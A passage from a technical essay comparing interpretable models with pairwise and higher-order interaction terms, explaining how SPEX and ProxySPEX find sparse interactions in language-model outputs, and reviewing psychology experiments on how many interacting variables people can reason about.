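| California Housing, error | 0.5721 | 0.4914 | 0.4865 | 0.5014 | 0.4428 |
| FICO credit data, ranking score | 0.7993 | 0.8011 | 0.8024 | 0.7936 | 0.7925 |
| CoverType, accuracy | 0.7359 | 0.7770 | 0.8857 | 0.9694 | 0.8860 |
| CUB-200 birds, accuracy | 0.7632 | 0.7762 | 0.7753 | 0.7684 | 0.7186 |
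| iNaturalist birds, accuracy | 0.4194 | 0.4689 | 0.4722 | 0.4584 | – |

(XGBoost combines hundreds of decision trees and has no limit on degree beyond the depth of its trees. The features for the two bird datasets are attributes such as the shape of the beak, which another network recognises in a photograph.)

On California Housing, pairs reduced the error by 14% and triples by a further 1%. On the credit data, even pairs hardly reduced it. Dubey and colleagues concluded that pairs were enough to match a deep network on every dataset except CoverType, where the task is to predict the type of forest on a plot of land. There, pairs reduced the error rate from 26% to 22% and triples reduced it to 11%, but the deep network's error rate was only 3%.

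CoverType is weaker evidence for triples than it seems. When Dubey and colleagues gave each feature eight learned curves instead of one, accuracy at degree three rose from 0.8857 to 0.9405. The degree was the same, so the improvement came from more flexible terms. SPAM's surfaces are sums of products of one-feature curves, which makes them less flexible than the surfaces a GA2M may use. Without a figure for degree two with eight curves, we can't tell how much of the shortfall at degree two came from missing triples and how much from inflexible surfaces.

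Pairs also fell short on Higgs, a dataset of simulated particle collisions. The error rate was 29.7% at degree one, 27.5% at degree two and 23.3% for XGBoost, so pairs closed about a third of the gap between degree one and XGBoost.

SPAM reduces the compute that terms need, but not the time it takes to read them. A low-rank polynomial normally gives some weight to every pair, so Dubey and colleagues added a penalty that pushes weights to zero. They found that 6% of the possible pairs were enough for competitive accuracy on the CUB-200 birds, which is still about 2,300 of the 38,503 pairs that 278 attributes form. They call pairs the "sweet spot" between accuracy and readability, though their tests with readers compared only explanations of degrees one and two.

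In *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions*, Watanabe, Kuramata and colleagues (2021) measured what pairs miss by training a GA2M, freezing it, and then training one unreadable term on all the features to predict the remaining errors. On California house prices, this term reduced the typical error from $50,489 to $49,924, or about 1%, which agrees well with SPAM's result. Requiring some curves to rise steadily, so that a higher local income could never lower the predicted price, reduced the error by 4%, which is more than the gain from all the higher interactions together.

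Watanabe and colleagues suggest using the size of the extra, unreadable term to judge how far to trust the readable part. This seems like good practice with any GA2M. If the extra term contributes little, the curves and surfaces describe nearly everything the combined model does.

### How much pairs add on newer benchmarks

*Interpretability-by-Design* makes a broader comparison of XGBoost and a GAM, on 14 regression datasets and 10 classification datasets. XGBoost was clearly more accurate on 12 of the regression datasets but only 5 of the classification datasets, so half of the classification problems gave no reason to use interactions. On the Adult income dataset, for example, both models had 87.0% accuracy.

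Where there was a gap, the errors listed for each dataset make it possible to calculate how much of it an EBM with pairs closed. The median is about two thirds for numerical outcomes and a little over 60% for categories. The range is wide:

| Dataset | GAM | GA2M | XGBoost | Share of gap closed by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn (accuracy) | 0.887 | 0.959 | 0.959 | 100% |
| Airfoil (error) | 4.54 | 2.05 | 1.54 | 83% |
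| Bike Sharing (error) | 100.2 | 54.8 | 39.4 | 75% |
| Energy (error) | 83.8 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 48% |
| Wine (error) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 25% |

The part of the gap that pairs leave open comes partly from the limit on the number of pairs, not only from missing triples and larger interactions. The EBM in this comparison could keep only 0.9 pairs per feature, or ten pairs for Bike Sharing. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) used a default setting that allows up to five pairs per feature. On a slightly different version of the bike data, that EBM had an error of 49.4 and closed 85% of the gap. On California Housing, its error was 0.462, slightly better than XGBoost's 0.469.

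Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a GA2M on far more data, the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. Their model uses smooth curves and includes every pair of features. It ranked 11th of 29 methods for numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 for both two-way and multi-way classification. Models of degree one did worse on the datasets they tried. Models of degree three took too much computation to run widely and brought no significant improvement in initial experiments, for which the paper gives no figures. The rankings are good evidence that models with pairwise terms are competitive on ordinary tabular data, but they don't measure how far the model trails the methods ranked above it in accuracy.

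In the same paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested their GA2M and LightGBM, another method that combines many decision trees, on data that differ from the training data. They cut a connected region out of the middle of each of 22 datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. They used a search procedure to choose regions that simple models predicted poorly. Both models were less accurate in the missing regions, but LightGBM's R² fell further on 18 of the 22 datasets. On average, it fell 0.25 further than the GA2M's (p = 0.006), but two datasets contributed more than half of that average, and the median difference was 0.12.

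This is an advantage for anyone who expects gaps in the training data, but it may not come from limiting the degree. The GA2M uses smooth curves, which continue sensibly across a gap, while trees are flat where they have no data. An EBM also uses pairwise terms but builds them from trees, so testing one on the same gaps would help show whether the advantage comes from the limited degree or the smooth curves.

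### One curve per region

Some interactions are easier to describe as a choice between curves than as a surface. In the Bike Sharing data, people rent bikes at the morning and evening rush hours on working days, and around midday on days off. A GA2M needs a surface over hour and working day to express this. *Interpretability-by-Design* proposes a model called CALM, which has two curves for the hour, labeled "working day" and "day off". At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

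CALM gives each feature a small decision tree that uses the other features to select its curve. A tree of depth one has one split and selects between two curves. A tree of depth two applies up to two splits in a row and selects from up to four curves, so the hour of the day can have separate curves for working days in the first and second years. The hour's contribution then depends on the hour, the type of day and the year, so the term has degree three, although the reader sees only a line. A tree of depth *m* allows up to 2^*m* curves per feature and terms of up to degree *m* + 1.

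To find the questions, the method first trains XGBoost on the data. For each row, it then varies only the hour and records how XGBoost's prediction changes. Without interactions, every row gives a curve of the same shape. If the shapes differ, the method looks for a question that divides the rows into two groups with more similar curves, and accepts it only if the spread falls by at least 5%. An interaction between hour and working day affects the curves of both features, so the method would propose a tree for each. It keeps a tree only if the tree explains at least one more percentage point of the variance in XGBoost's predictions, which usually removes the duplicate. Finally, it sets XGBoost aside and fits the curves to the original data, as an EBM does.

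Three artificial datasets, each with 1,000 points and three features, show where the models differ. The table gives R².

| What determines the effect of *x*₃ | GAM | GA2M | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sign of *x*₂ | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| the signs of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
| the exact value of *x*₂ | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

In the second dataset, the part of the output that involves *x*₃ is one of four curves:

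| | *x*₂ positive | *x*₂ negative |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ positive | 2 sin(π*x*₃/2) | 2 cos(π*x*₃/2) |
| *x*₁ negative | 2 sin(2π*x*₃) | 2 cos(2π*x*₃) |

No GA2M can reproduce this table. For each value of *x*₃, we can add the two outputs where *x*₁ and *x*₂ have the same sign and subtract the two where their signs differ. In a GA2M, the result is the same for every value of *x*₃, because the surfaces that contain *x*₃ cancel out and the surface for *x*₁ and *x*₂ does not depend on it. In the data, the result is 0 when *x*₃ is 0 and 4 when *x*₃ is 1. Better fitting or more data would not remove this error. Models limited to pairwise terms fail in this way whenever the interaction between two features depends on a third.

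The second artificial dataset consists of the kind of switches that CALM can express, so CALM was bound to do well on it. Of the 24 real datasets, the EBM with pairs was clearly more accurate on 11 and CALM on one, with no clear difference on the other 12. The one where CALM was more accurate involved predicting the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from voice recordings, where its error was 2.12 against the EBM's 2.57. Three-feature switches may matter there, though the comparison does not prove it. CALM never did clearly worse than a GAM.

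Deeper trees made CALM more accurate. This table gives the median share of the accuracy gap between a GAM and XGBoost that each model closed. The last column is the calculation from the previous section.

| Outcome | CALM, depth 1 | CALM, depth 2 | CALM, depth 3 | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number (12 datasets) | 17% | 37% | 49% | about 67% |
| category (5 datasets) | 17% | 31% | 41% | about 63% |

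Even at depth three, where its terms can contain four features, CALM closed less of the gap than two-feature surfaces did. Its curves switch abruptly at a threshold, while a surface can change gradually with both features. Allowing more features per term therefore does not guarantee higher accuracy, because the permitted shape of each term also matters.

A single CALM plot shows the exact effect of a change only if the change doesn't cross one of the plot's dotted lines. These lines mark where the model switches to a different curve for another feature. For example, the model has one temperature curve for night and another for day, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 also changes the temperature's contribution. In the simplest bike model, crossing that line on the hour plot adds between 36 and 334 rentals on top of the change in the hour's curve, depending on the other features.

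### Simpler surfaces

Koike thinks the problem with GA2Ms is the shape of their surfaces. The heat maps that EBMs learn often have irregular contours and sharp local bumps, which are hard to check against expert knowledge. In Koike's model, BAM, every term is a single smooth hill or valley over two features, with roughly elliptical contours. Eight numbers describe it: a height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle, and four widths, since each side can slope differently. The model learns which two features each term uses, and a term is a single-feature curve only if the model chooses the same feature twice.

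A version with three terms predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The first term is a hill that raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class. The second is a valley that lowers it for older passengers in third class. The third is a hill that raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the three terms and a constant add up to −1.919 on the log-odds scale, or a 13% chance of survival.

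With 15 terms, BAM had an error of 66.0 on the bike data, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for one with pairs. BAM therefore got most of the benefit of pairs with terms that take only eight numbers each. But on California Housing its error was 0.589, worse than the 0.550 of an EBM that used only curves. Simple hills suit the bike data, where the interaction between hour and working day dominates, but 15 of them apparently cannot reproduce how house prices depend on location. Koike describes BAM's accuracy as comparable to that of standard GAMs, which is fair on average, but the differences on individual datasets are large in both directions.

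Koike's claim that hills are easier to read is plausible, but the paper does not test it on readers.

### Limiting the degree and limiting the reading

The heat-map argument applies to one plot at a time. Limiting terms to degree two lets a reader see every term, but, as with parity terms, it does little to limit how many there are. The Bike Sharing results in *Interpretability-by-Design* show the difference between being able to see every term and having few of them.

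| Model | Highest degree allowed | Plots or curves added to the GAM | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 1 | none | 100.2 |
| CALM, depth 1 | 2 | about 2 curves | 73.7 |
| CALM, depth 2 | 3 | about 5 curves | 62.4 |
| EBM with pairs | 2 | 10 surfaces | 54.8 |
| NODE-GA2M | 2 | about 54 surfaces | 54.5 |
| CALM, depth 6 | 7 | up to 63 curves per feature | 48.7 |
| XGBoost | no fixed limit | – | 39.4 |

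NODE-GA2M, which learns its surfaces with a kind of neural decision tree, has the same degree and nearly the same accuracy as the EBM but more than five times as many surfaces. Someone who asked only for a model of degree two might get either. CALM of depth two exceeds the degree limit but adds only about five labelled lines to the GAM. At depth six it is more accurate than both GA2Ms, but its 64 curves for the hour variable are too many for anyone to take in.

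Counting the plots also underestimates the work, because the reader may need several of them to answer one question. Suppose someone wants to know how predicted rentals change between 8 am and 10 am on a working day. In the simplest CALM, they fall by 353, which the reader can take from one curve. In the GA2M, the hour appears in one curve and seven surfaces, and the change depends on the weather, the season and other features. For nine tenths of the working-day rows, the fall is between 257 and 430.

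The GA2M predicts rentals more accurately than the simplest CALM, so some of the differences between days that CALM averages away are probably real. CALM's single number describes CALM exactly, but it may describe when people rent bikes less accurately than the GA2M does.

A designer can directly limit how much people have to read to understand a model. CALM has a setting that caps the total number of interactions, where each interaction is a feature paired with another feature that selects its curve. In BAM, the designer chooses the number of hills, and accuracy generally rises with that number. The designer can plot accuracy against the number of interactions or hills and stop when adding another would improve accuracy too little to justify the extra reading. The same method works for a GA2M, where the designer sets the number of surfaces, but for most of the GA2Ms in these comparisons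 that number was either a default or a fixed ratio to the number of features.

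## Explaining language models with a few terms of any degree

A program can choose surfaces for a table with a dozen columns by trying every pair of columns and keeping the best. This doesn't work for text, because an input of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 8.3 trillion terms of up to five words. A regression like the one in Harmonica needs a column for every term it might use, and that would be too many to hold in a computer's memory.

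The alternative is to choose the terms using the model's outputs. This requires the model to be sparse, meaning that a few parity terms have large coefficients and nearly all the others have coefficients close to zero. The large terms are hard to find without checking every candidate, but Kang and colleagues' SPEX (Spectral Explainer) does this for inputs of about 1,000 features.

### How SPEX finds the large terms

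SPEX chooses its masking patterns so that many coefficients combine into a few sums. Suppose an input has three features, and the model's only large parity term is 0.75*x*₁*x*₂. Testing every pattern would take eight runs. Now let two switches, *u* and *v*, control all three features, with *x*₁ = *u*, *x*₂ = *v* and *x*₃ = *uv*. The switches have only four settings, which give four patterns, and some terms are identical on all four.

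| Term in the switches | Model terms that collapse into it |
|---|---|
| 1 | the constant and *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ |
| *u* | *x*₁ and *x*₂*x*₃ |
| *v* | *x*₂ and *x*₁*x*₃ |
| *uv* | *x*₃ and *x*₁*x*₂ |

The Fourier expansion of the four outputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each row. Here the last row gives 0.75 and the others give 0.

SPEX normally uses eight switches, which have 256 settings, and each feature responds to a random selection of them. This groups all 2ⁿ coefficients into 256 sums. If 100 coefficients are large and fall into the sums at random, about two thirds of them will be the only large coefficient in their sum. SPEX repeats the procedure with three different random selections, so a large coefficient that shares its sum with another in one selection will probably be the only large one in its sum in a different selection.

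The next step is to identify which term produced each sum. In the example, 0.75 could belong to *x*₃ or to *x*₁*x*₂. Repeating the four runs with feature 1 flipped (masked where it was kept and kept where it was masked) turns the sum into −0.75, so the term contains feature 1. Flipping feature 3 leaves the sum unchanged, so the term does not contain feature 3.

Flipping features one at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 words. SPEX instead flips groups of features, and a term changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the term's features. SPEX takes the groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Such a code adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can repair a few wrong bits. Each check bit records whether a certain group of message bits contains an odd number of ones, which is the same information that a sign change provides.

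In SPEX, the message is a row of zeros and ones that marks which features are in the term. The sign changes supply the check bits but not the message, so SPEX enters a zero for every feature and has the decoder repair the row. Each feature in the term then counts as an error, and so does each sign that the smaller coefficients reversed. Kang and colleagues set the code to repair up to five errors, so it can recover a term of three features despite two wrong signs, but never a term of six features.

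SPEX therefore has a degree limit, but raising it adds relatively few runs. For 1,000 words, raising the limit from five features to six takes about 20% more runs, while the number of possible terms grows 166-fold.

After decoding a term, SPEX estimates its coefficient and subtracts that coefficient from every sum that contains the term. This may leave another large term alone in its sum, so the search continues until the decoder finds no more terms. The explanation is the weighted sum of the terms found.

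For 1,000 words, SPEX needs 43,008 runs, because it uses 55 groups and one unflipped version, each with 256 switch settings and three random selections. For 100 features, it needs 31,488. With 11 features or fewer, there are at most 2,048 patterns, so testing them all takes fewer runs.

### How many features the terms need

Kang and colleagues report that the terms with large coefficients usually have fewer than five features, which is why they limited terms to five. SPEX cannot test this because it cannot detect terms above that limit. Better evidence comes from short inputs, where they also used the Faith-Banzhaf index to fit every term up to a fixed degree. The table gives R² over random masking patterns.

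| Input | Degree 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |

For the reviews, the model is DistilBERT, a small language model trained here to classify sentiment. Pairs capture nearly all of its behavior on short reviews. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For these questions, the features are whole sentences and the model is a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Even terms of degree four leave 16% of the variance unexplained there. "Low degree" therefore describes the sentiment classifier well and the question-answering model less well.

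The table also shows that when a complete list of terms is feasible, SPEX is at most slightly more faithful than the list, and sometimes less faithful. Its advantage is that it still works when the list would be too long. The next table compares SPEX with the best linear explanation on longer film reviews.

| Words in the review | Terms found by SPEX | R², SPEX | R², linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
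| 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 512–1,013 | 86 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

As reviews get longer, fidelity falls along with the number of terms, so SPEX is probably missing more of them. In the longest reviews, 29% of the variance lies in terms that it did not find or did not estimate well. The second column is therefore not evidence that the model treats long reviews more simply.

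For reviews of more than about 128 words, SPEX's explanation has fewer terms than the review has words, but is still clearly more faithful than a linear explanation, which gives each word a separate weight. SPEX's advantage is smaller on DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. For paragraphs of 256 to 511 words, SPEX explained 48% of the variance, and the best linear explanation explained 44%.

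### Using the hierarchy among terms

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by using a second regularity. When a term is large, the terms made from some of its features tend to be large too. They measured this with the direct subset rate. For each of the *k* largest terms, they removed one feature at a time and calculated the fraction of the resulting terms that were also among the *k* largest. The rate is the average of these fractions. If the four largest terms are the constant, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁*x*₃, the first three score 1 and the last scores ½, because *x*₁ is on the list but *x*₃ is not. The rate is then 7/8.

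The rate was above 80% for 20 film reviews and for 20 images with captions. Single features inflate this rate, because each one scores 1 whenever the constant is on the list. A list with the constant, 60 single features and 40 pairs would reach 80% even if each pair had only one of its two features on the list. Butler and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share of terms with all of their subsets on the list. This share fell somewhat on longer lists but stayed high, which is better evidence of a hierarchy.

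We should expect some hierarchy if the model responds to conjunctions. The fraud filter's seven equal parity terms form a perfect hierarchy, even though they come from one simple rule.

ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy in three steps:

1. Mask features at random and run the language model on each masked input.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model that XGBoost fits, to predict the outputs from the masks.
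3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.

Trees suit this task because they add one feature at a time. A tree that has split on "never" can split on "fails" next and capture the interaction between the two words. The trees are a proxy for the language model. They take less compute to run, and the program can analyse them exactly.

The third step works upwards from the ends of each tree. For example, a tree that reproduces the invented scores for "never fails" might split on "never" first. With *x*₁ for "never" and *x*₂ for "fails", the score is −½ − ½*x*₂ in the branch where "never" is masked and *x*₂ in the other branch. Averaging the two branches gives the terms without *x*₁, which are −0.25 + 0.25*x*₂. Multiplying half the difference between them by *x*₁ gives the terms that contain *x*₁, which are 0.25*x*₁ + 0.75*x*₁*x*₂. The sum of all these terms is the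 Fourier expansion from earlier. For a larger tree, the program repeats the calculation at every split. It then adds up the results for all the trees.

About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set of trees for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images. Butler and colleagues also tested HotpotQA and DROP. On average, ProxySPEX reconstructed outputs about 15–25% more faithfully than a linear explanation, whose fidelity levelled off as the number of runs increased.

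ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same fidelity. For 100 features, the tests used about 1,300 to 5,300 runs. With so few runs, SPEX was often no better than a linear explanation. The speedup was smaller, about threefold on the film reviews and fivefold on the images, because fitting the trees also takes time.

The method does worse when the hierarchy is missing. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten terms of five features each, with none of the smaller terms, and the trees had trouble learning it. This is because a tree chooses each split by how much it improves the prediction, and in a pure five-way parity, no split helps until the tree has split on the other four features. If the trees missed such terms, ProxySPEX could make a model that relied on them look simple. The problem would show up in the fidelity score, so anyone using the method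 should report that score with each explanation.

### Later tests

Most of these experiments used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. DistilBERT dates from 2019. The main text of *ProxySPEX* lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the question-answering tests, while its appendix lists one with 3 billion.

More recent work supports the sparsity assumption. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that the vast majority of interactions in language models are close to zero and only a small fraction are relatively large. These tests do not cover frontier models that reason at length before answering. Such a model might combine more parts of its input, and each of the thousands of runs would take more compute.

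In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested a successor called ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs. Like ProxySPEX, it fits boosted trees, but it calculates interaction values directly from them without first listing Fourier coefficients. That list can grow exponentially with tree depth, and Thies and colleagues argue that ProxySPEX has to shorten it so much that it loses accuracy. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and extracted the interactions much faster.

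This is compatible with the finding that 200 coefficients are enough, because the two papers measure different things. Butler and colleagues measured how well the explanation reproduces the model's outputs, which depends on the sum of the squared coefficients. Thies and colleagues measured errors in interaction values such as Shapley interactions, each of which adds up the coefficients of many larger terms. A thousand tiny coefficients can matter in such a sum even when their squares are negligible. A short list of coefficients can therefore predict the model's outputs well but give inaccurate Shapley interactions.

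The trees are also not always necessary. On some datasets, an ordinary regression on interaction terms did as well or better, though regression becomes impractical when there are many features or the terms are large.

Sometimes a linear explanation is enough, but interactions can also matter. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads of a Llama model (the components that pass information between words) as features. They switched off random sets of heads in three layers and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. ProxySPEX was better than a linear method at choosing which heads to keep, and interactions within a layer mattered more in the later layers.

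But *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) needed no interactions to find the heads that Llama 3.1 8B uses for mathematics. Its method gives each head one weight. With 300 runs, it performed about as well as ProxySPEX with 500, even though it searched all 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96. The comparison gave ProxySPEX a tenth of the 5,000 runs in its original experiment, so it does not show that interactions between heads are unimportant. But it suggests trying a linear explanation first when the aim is only to find the important features.

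### Why transformers might favour low degree

Research on why language models would have low degree has focused on sensitivity. A yes/no function's sensitivity at an input is the number of features that would each change the answer if changed alone. Its average sensitivity equals the average degree of its parity terms, with each term weighted by its squared coefficient. A function with low average sensitivity therefore cannot have much weight at high degree. If the average sensitivity is 1.5, for example, a bound that Haris and colleagues use puts at most a tenth of the weight at degree 15 or higher.

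Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, explain why high sensitivity is hard for transformers. An attention layer averages over the whole input, so changing one of *N* features shifts the result by only about 1/*N*. Layer normalisation, a later step that rescales the numbers, can magnify this shift, but only if the numbers were almost equal to one another beforehand, which is true for very few parameter settings.

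Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with random parameters almost surely has inputs of sensitivity zero, where no single change alters the answer, once the inputs are long enough. The parity of all the features has no such inputs, since every change reverses it, so a random transformer almost surely fails to compute it for long inputs. This bias toward low sensitivity comes from the transformer and not just from the scarcity of sensitive functions, since a function with answers chosen by coin flips would have an input of sensitivity zero only about 63% of the time.

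However, the theorem does not show a preference for low degree. It also rules out the function that copies the first feature, which has degree one, because changing that feature always changes the answer. But it does not rule out a majority vote, which has terms of both low and high degree.

The theorem also concerns extremely long inputs. In experiments with inputs of moderate length, small transformers learned the copying function and the majority vote, but not the parity. The bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training, although the proof covers only random parameters. This work gives a good reason to expect few very long parities in language models, but it does not explain why most large terms should have fewer than five features.

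### Whether a short list is readable

Two hundred terms are a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible terms, but still a lot to read. At two seconds per weight, reading them takes almost seven minutes. To predict what happens when one word is missing, the reader must then change the affected signs and add up all 200 terms again. Showing only the largest few terms would be quicker but less faithful, because fidelity rises steadily as terms are added.

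Translating the result into conjunctions can shorten it, as it does for the fraud filter. The translation adds no new terms if the list already contains every subset of each term, but it amplifies errors in the coefficients. Neither SPEX paper tests whether people understand either version. Both acknowledge that interactions can be hard for people to interpret, and Butler and colleagues write that interactions are harder to parse than single-feature scores.

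A single term can still be informative. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, an ethical puzzle, so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. They asked GPT-4o mini whether it is true that "you should not pull the lever", and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a negative interaction between four words: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that these words call up the original puzzle, to which the model may have overfitted.

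This explanation is plausible, and scores for single words would not have suggested it so clearly. But it rests on one prompt, and the natural test would be to replace the four words and see whether the answer improves. An experiment with a Llama model, which answered correctly 11.8% of the time, came closer to such a test. SPEX found a strong interaction among the words "you haven't yet", from a final sentence about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, but this does not show that the three-word combination was responsible, because the rest of the sentence was deleted too.

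Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX with human judgement. For each HotpotQA question, people had marked the sentences needed to answer it, never more than three. The researchers took the ten most important terms in each explanation and calculated what share of each term's sentences people had marked. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf with terms up to degree three, and it needed far fewer runs. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important three-sentence term consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

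This is good evidence that SPEX can find the relevant sentences in a long text, but much weaker evidence about interactions. If people marked sentences A, B and C as relevant, the term for A alone gets a full score, and so do the pair AB and the triple ABC. An explanation could therefore score well without getting any of the combinations right. The marks also do not show how the sentences combine. The model might need both A and B, or either one might be enough.

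Sanchez and Yu (2026) make a similar objection in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. They note that the human annotations are a flat set, while SPEX outputs Boolean interactions, so the overlap does not show that people can understand or use those interactions. They add that researchers still find complex interactions between words or phrases difficult to interpret. In their five-part assessment, they rate SPEX "unaddressed" on whether different readers would take the same meaning from it. Yu co-wrote both SPEX and ProxySPEX, which makes the criticism more credible, although the paper reports no new experiment with readers.

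Sanchez and Yu contrast SPEX with iterative random forests, which look for stable combinations of features in many decision trees. In a study of a heart disease, biologists did a blinded review of the genes and pairs of genes that this method had found, along with random and middle-ranked interactions as controls. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five genes and interactions the method had suggested. Specialists can evidently work with some interactions, at least when the features are genes they already study and the list is short. A comparable test of SPEX would mix its terms with random ones and ask people to predict the model's answer when one of the marked sentences is missing.

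## How many interacting variables people can reason about

Psychologists have measured how many variables people can consider together, though not for explanations of machine-learning models. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues asked 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. All of them had experience with such data, so most readers of an explanation would probably do worse.

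### Interactions in bar graphs

Each problem showed bar graphs of fictitious data on an everyday topic, such as how much people like different cakes, and an incomplete description of the data. Participants had to choose the words that made the description match the graphs. Every variable had two values, such as fresh and frozen.

Each added variable makes the problem harder by adding another layer of comparison. Suppose adults rate fresh chocolate cake 2 points above frozen chocolate cake, and fresh carrot cake 5 points above frozen carrot cake. Their preference for fresh cake is 3 points stronger for carrot than for chocolate, which is a two-way interaction. If it is only 1 point stronger among children, the 2-point difference between adults and children is a three-way interaction. In *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland press release about the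 study, Graeme Halford described four-way interactions as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars".

The order of such an interaction is the same as the degree of a term. A graph with *k* two-valued variables has 2ᵏ bars, and the *k*-way interaction is the sum of half the bars' heights minus the sum of the other half. Apart from scale, this is the Fourier coefficient of the parity term of all *k* variables. The quantity on the vertical axis, here how much people like the cake, is not one of the *k* variables.

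Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process. Larger graphs probably don't explain the drop from three to four, because the researchers compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems and kept the number of bars and amount of text as similar as possible. Participants' confidence also fell as the number of interacting variables increased. A typical comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

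Halford also said in the press release that four dimensions are the most that humans can conceive of, which is a much broader claim than an experiment with bar graphs can support. The experiment shows a limit on working out how the effect of one variable depends on several others at once. The researchers deliberately chose problems that people cannot easily split into smaller ones, but many functions of high degree can be split. "All ten documents are present" has parity degree ten, yet a clerk can check the documents one at a time. Even the parity of ten switches is easy to work out by counting the ones that are off.

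### Chunking

People can partly avoid this limit by treating a familiar combination as a single item, or chunk. The blog post *How many variables can we track?* quotes an account of the research that gives the example of a baker who thinks of "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step instead of three ingredients. Halford and colleagues' descriptions also encouraged chunking by presenting the preference for fresh over frozen cake as one thing, which the other variables then strengthened or weakened.

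The highest degree a person can follow therefore depends on what that person already knows. A loan officer who thinks of debt and income as a single ratio, for example, can consider other variables alongside it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may easily understand a particular term of degree four, which is plausible if the combination has a familiar name. But a combination of four words that a program such as SPEX picks out of a long text will rarely have one.

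A chunk is less useful for answering questions about its parts, such as how a score would change if one word were missing. To predict what happens without the egg, the baker has to think about the separate ingredients again.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

Interactions among the same number of variables can differ in difficulty. The best-known evidence is a category-learning experiment that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published in 1961. Their eight objects covered every combination of three two-valued features, such as colour, shape and size. Learners saw one object at a time, guessed whether it belonged to group A or B, and then heard the correct answer.

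There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects for group A. These fall into six types if we count two choices as the same when they differ only by swapping features or swapping the two values of a feature. The table gives an example of each type, using objects that are black or white, circles or triangles, and large or small. The percentages are shares of variance in the parity basis, calculated from the lists of objects in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*.

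| Type | Objects in group A | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | black objects | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| II | black circles and white triangles | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| III | if large, the black ones; if small, the circles | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| IV | objects with at least two of: black, circle, large | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| V | black objects, but with the small black triangle replaced by the small white one | 25% | 50% | 25% |
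| VI | objects with an odd number of: black, circle, large | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The percentages are calculated by giving each object in group A the value +1 and each object in group B the value −1. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so each squared Fourier coefficient is its term's share of the variance. In type III, for example, the value matches the colour code (+1 for black, −1 for white) for six of the eight objects and differs for two, so the coefficient for colour is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. The coefficient for shape is also ½, and the coefficient for size is 0. Single features therefore account for ¼ + ¼ = ½ of the variance, and pairs of features account for the other half. Type IV is the majority vote from an earlier section.

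Learners made the fewest errors on type I, then on type II. Types III, IV and V were harder and about equal, and type VI was the hardest. *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013) reports that researchers have replicated this order many times, and cites *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck, Palmeri and colleagues, 1994) as one of the replications.

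Degree alone does not predict the order of difficulty. A weighted sum of single features captures three quarters of the variance in type IV and none in type II, but people learned type II more easily. The number of terms does not predict the order either. Types II and VI each consist of a single parity term, while type IV has four.

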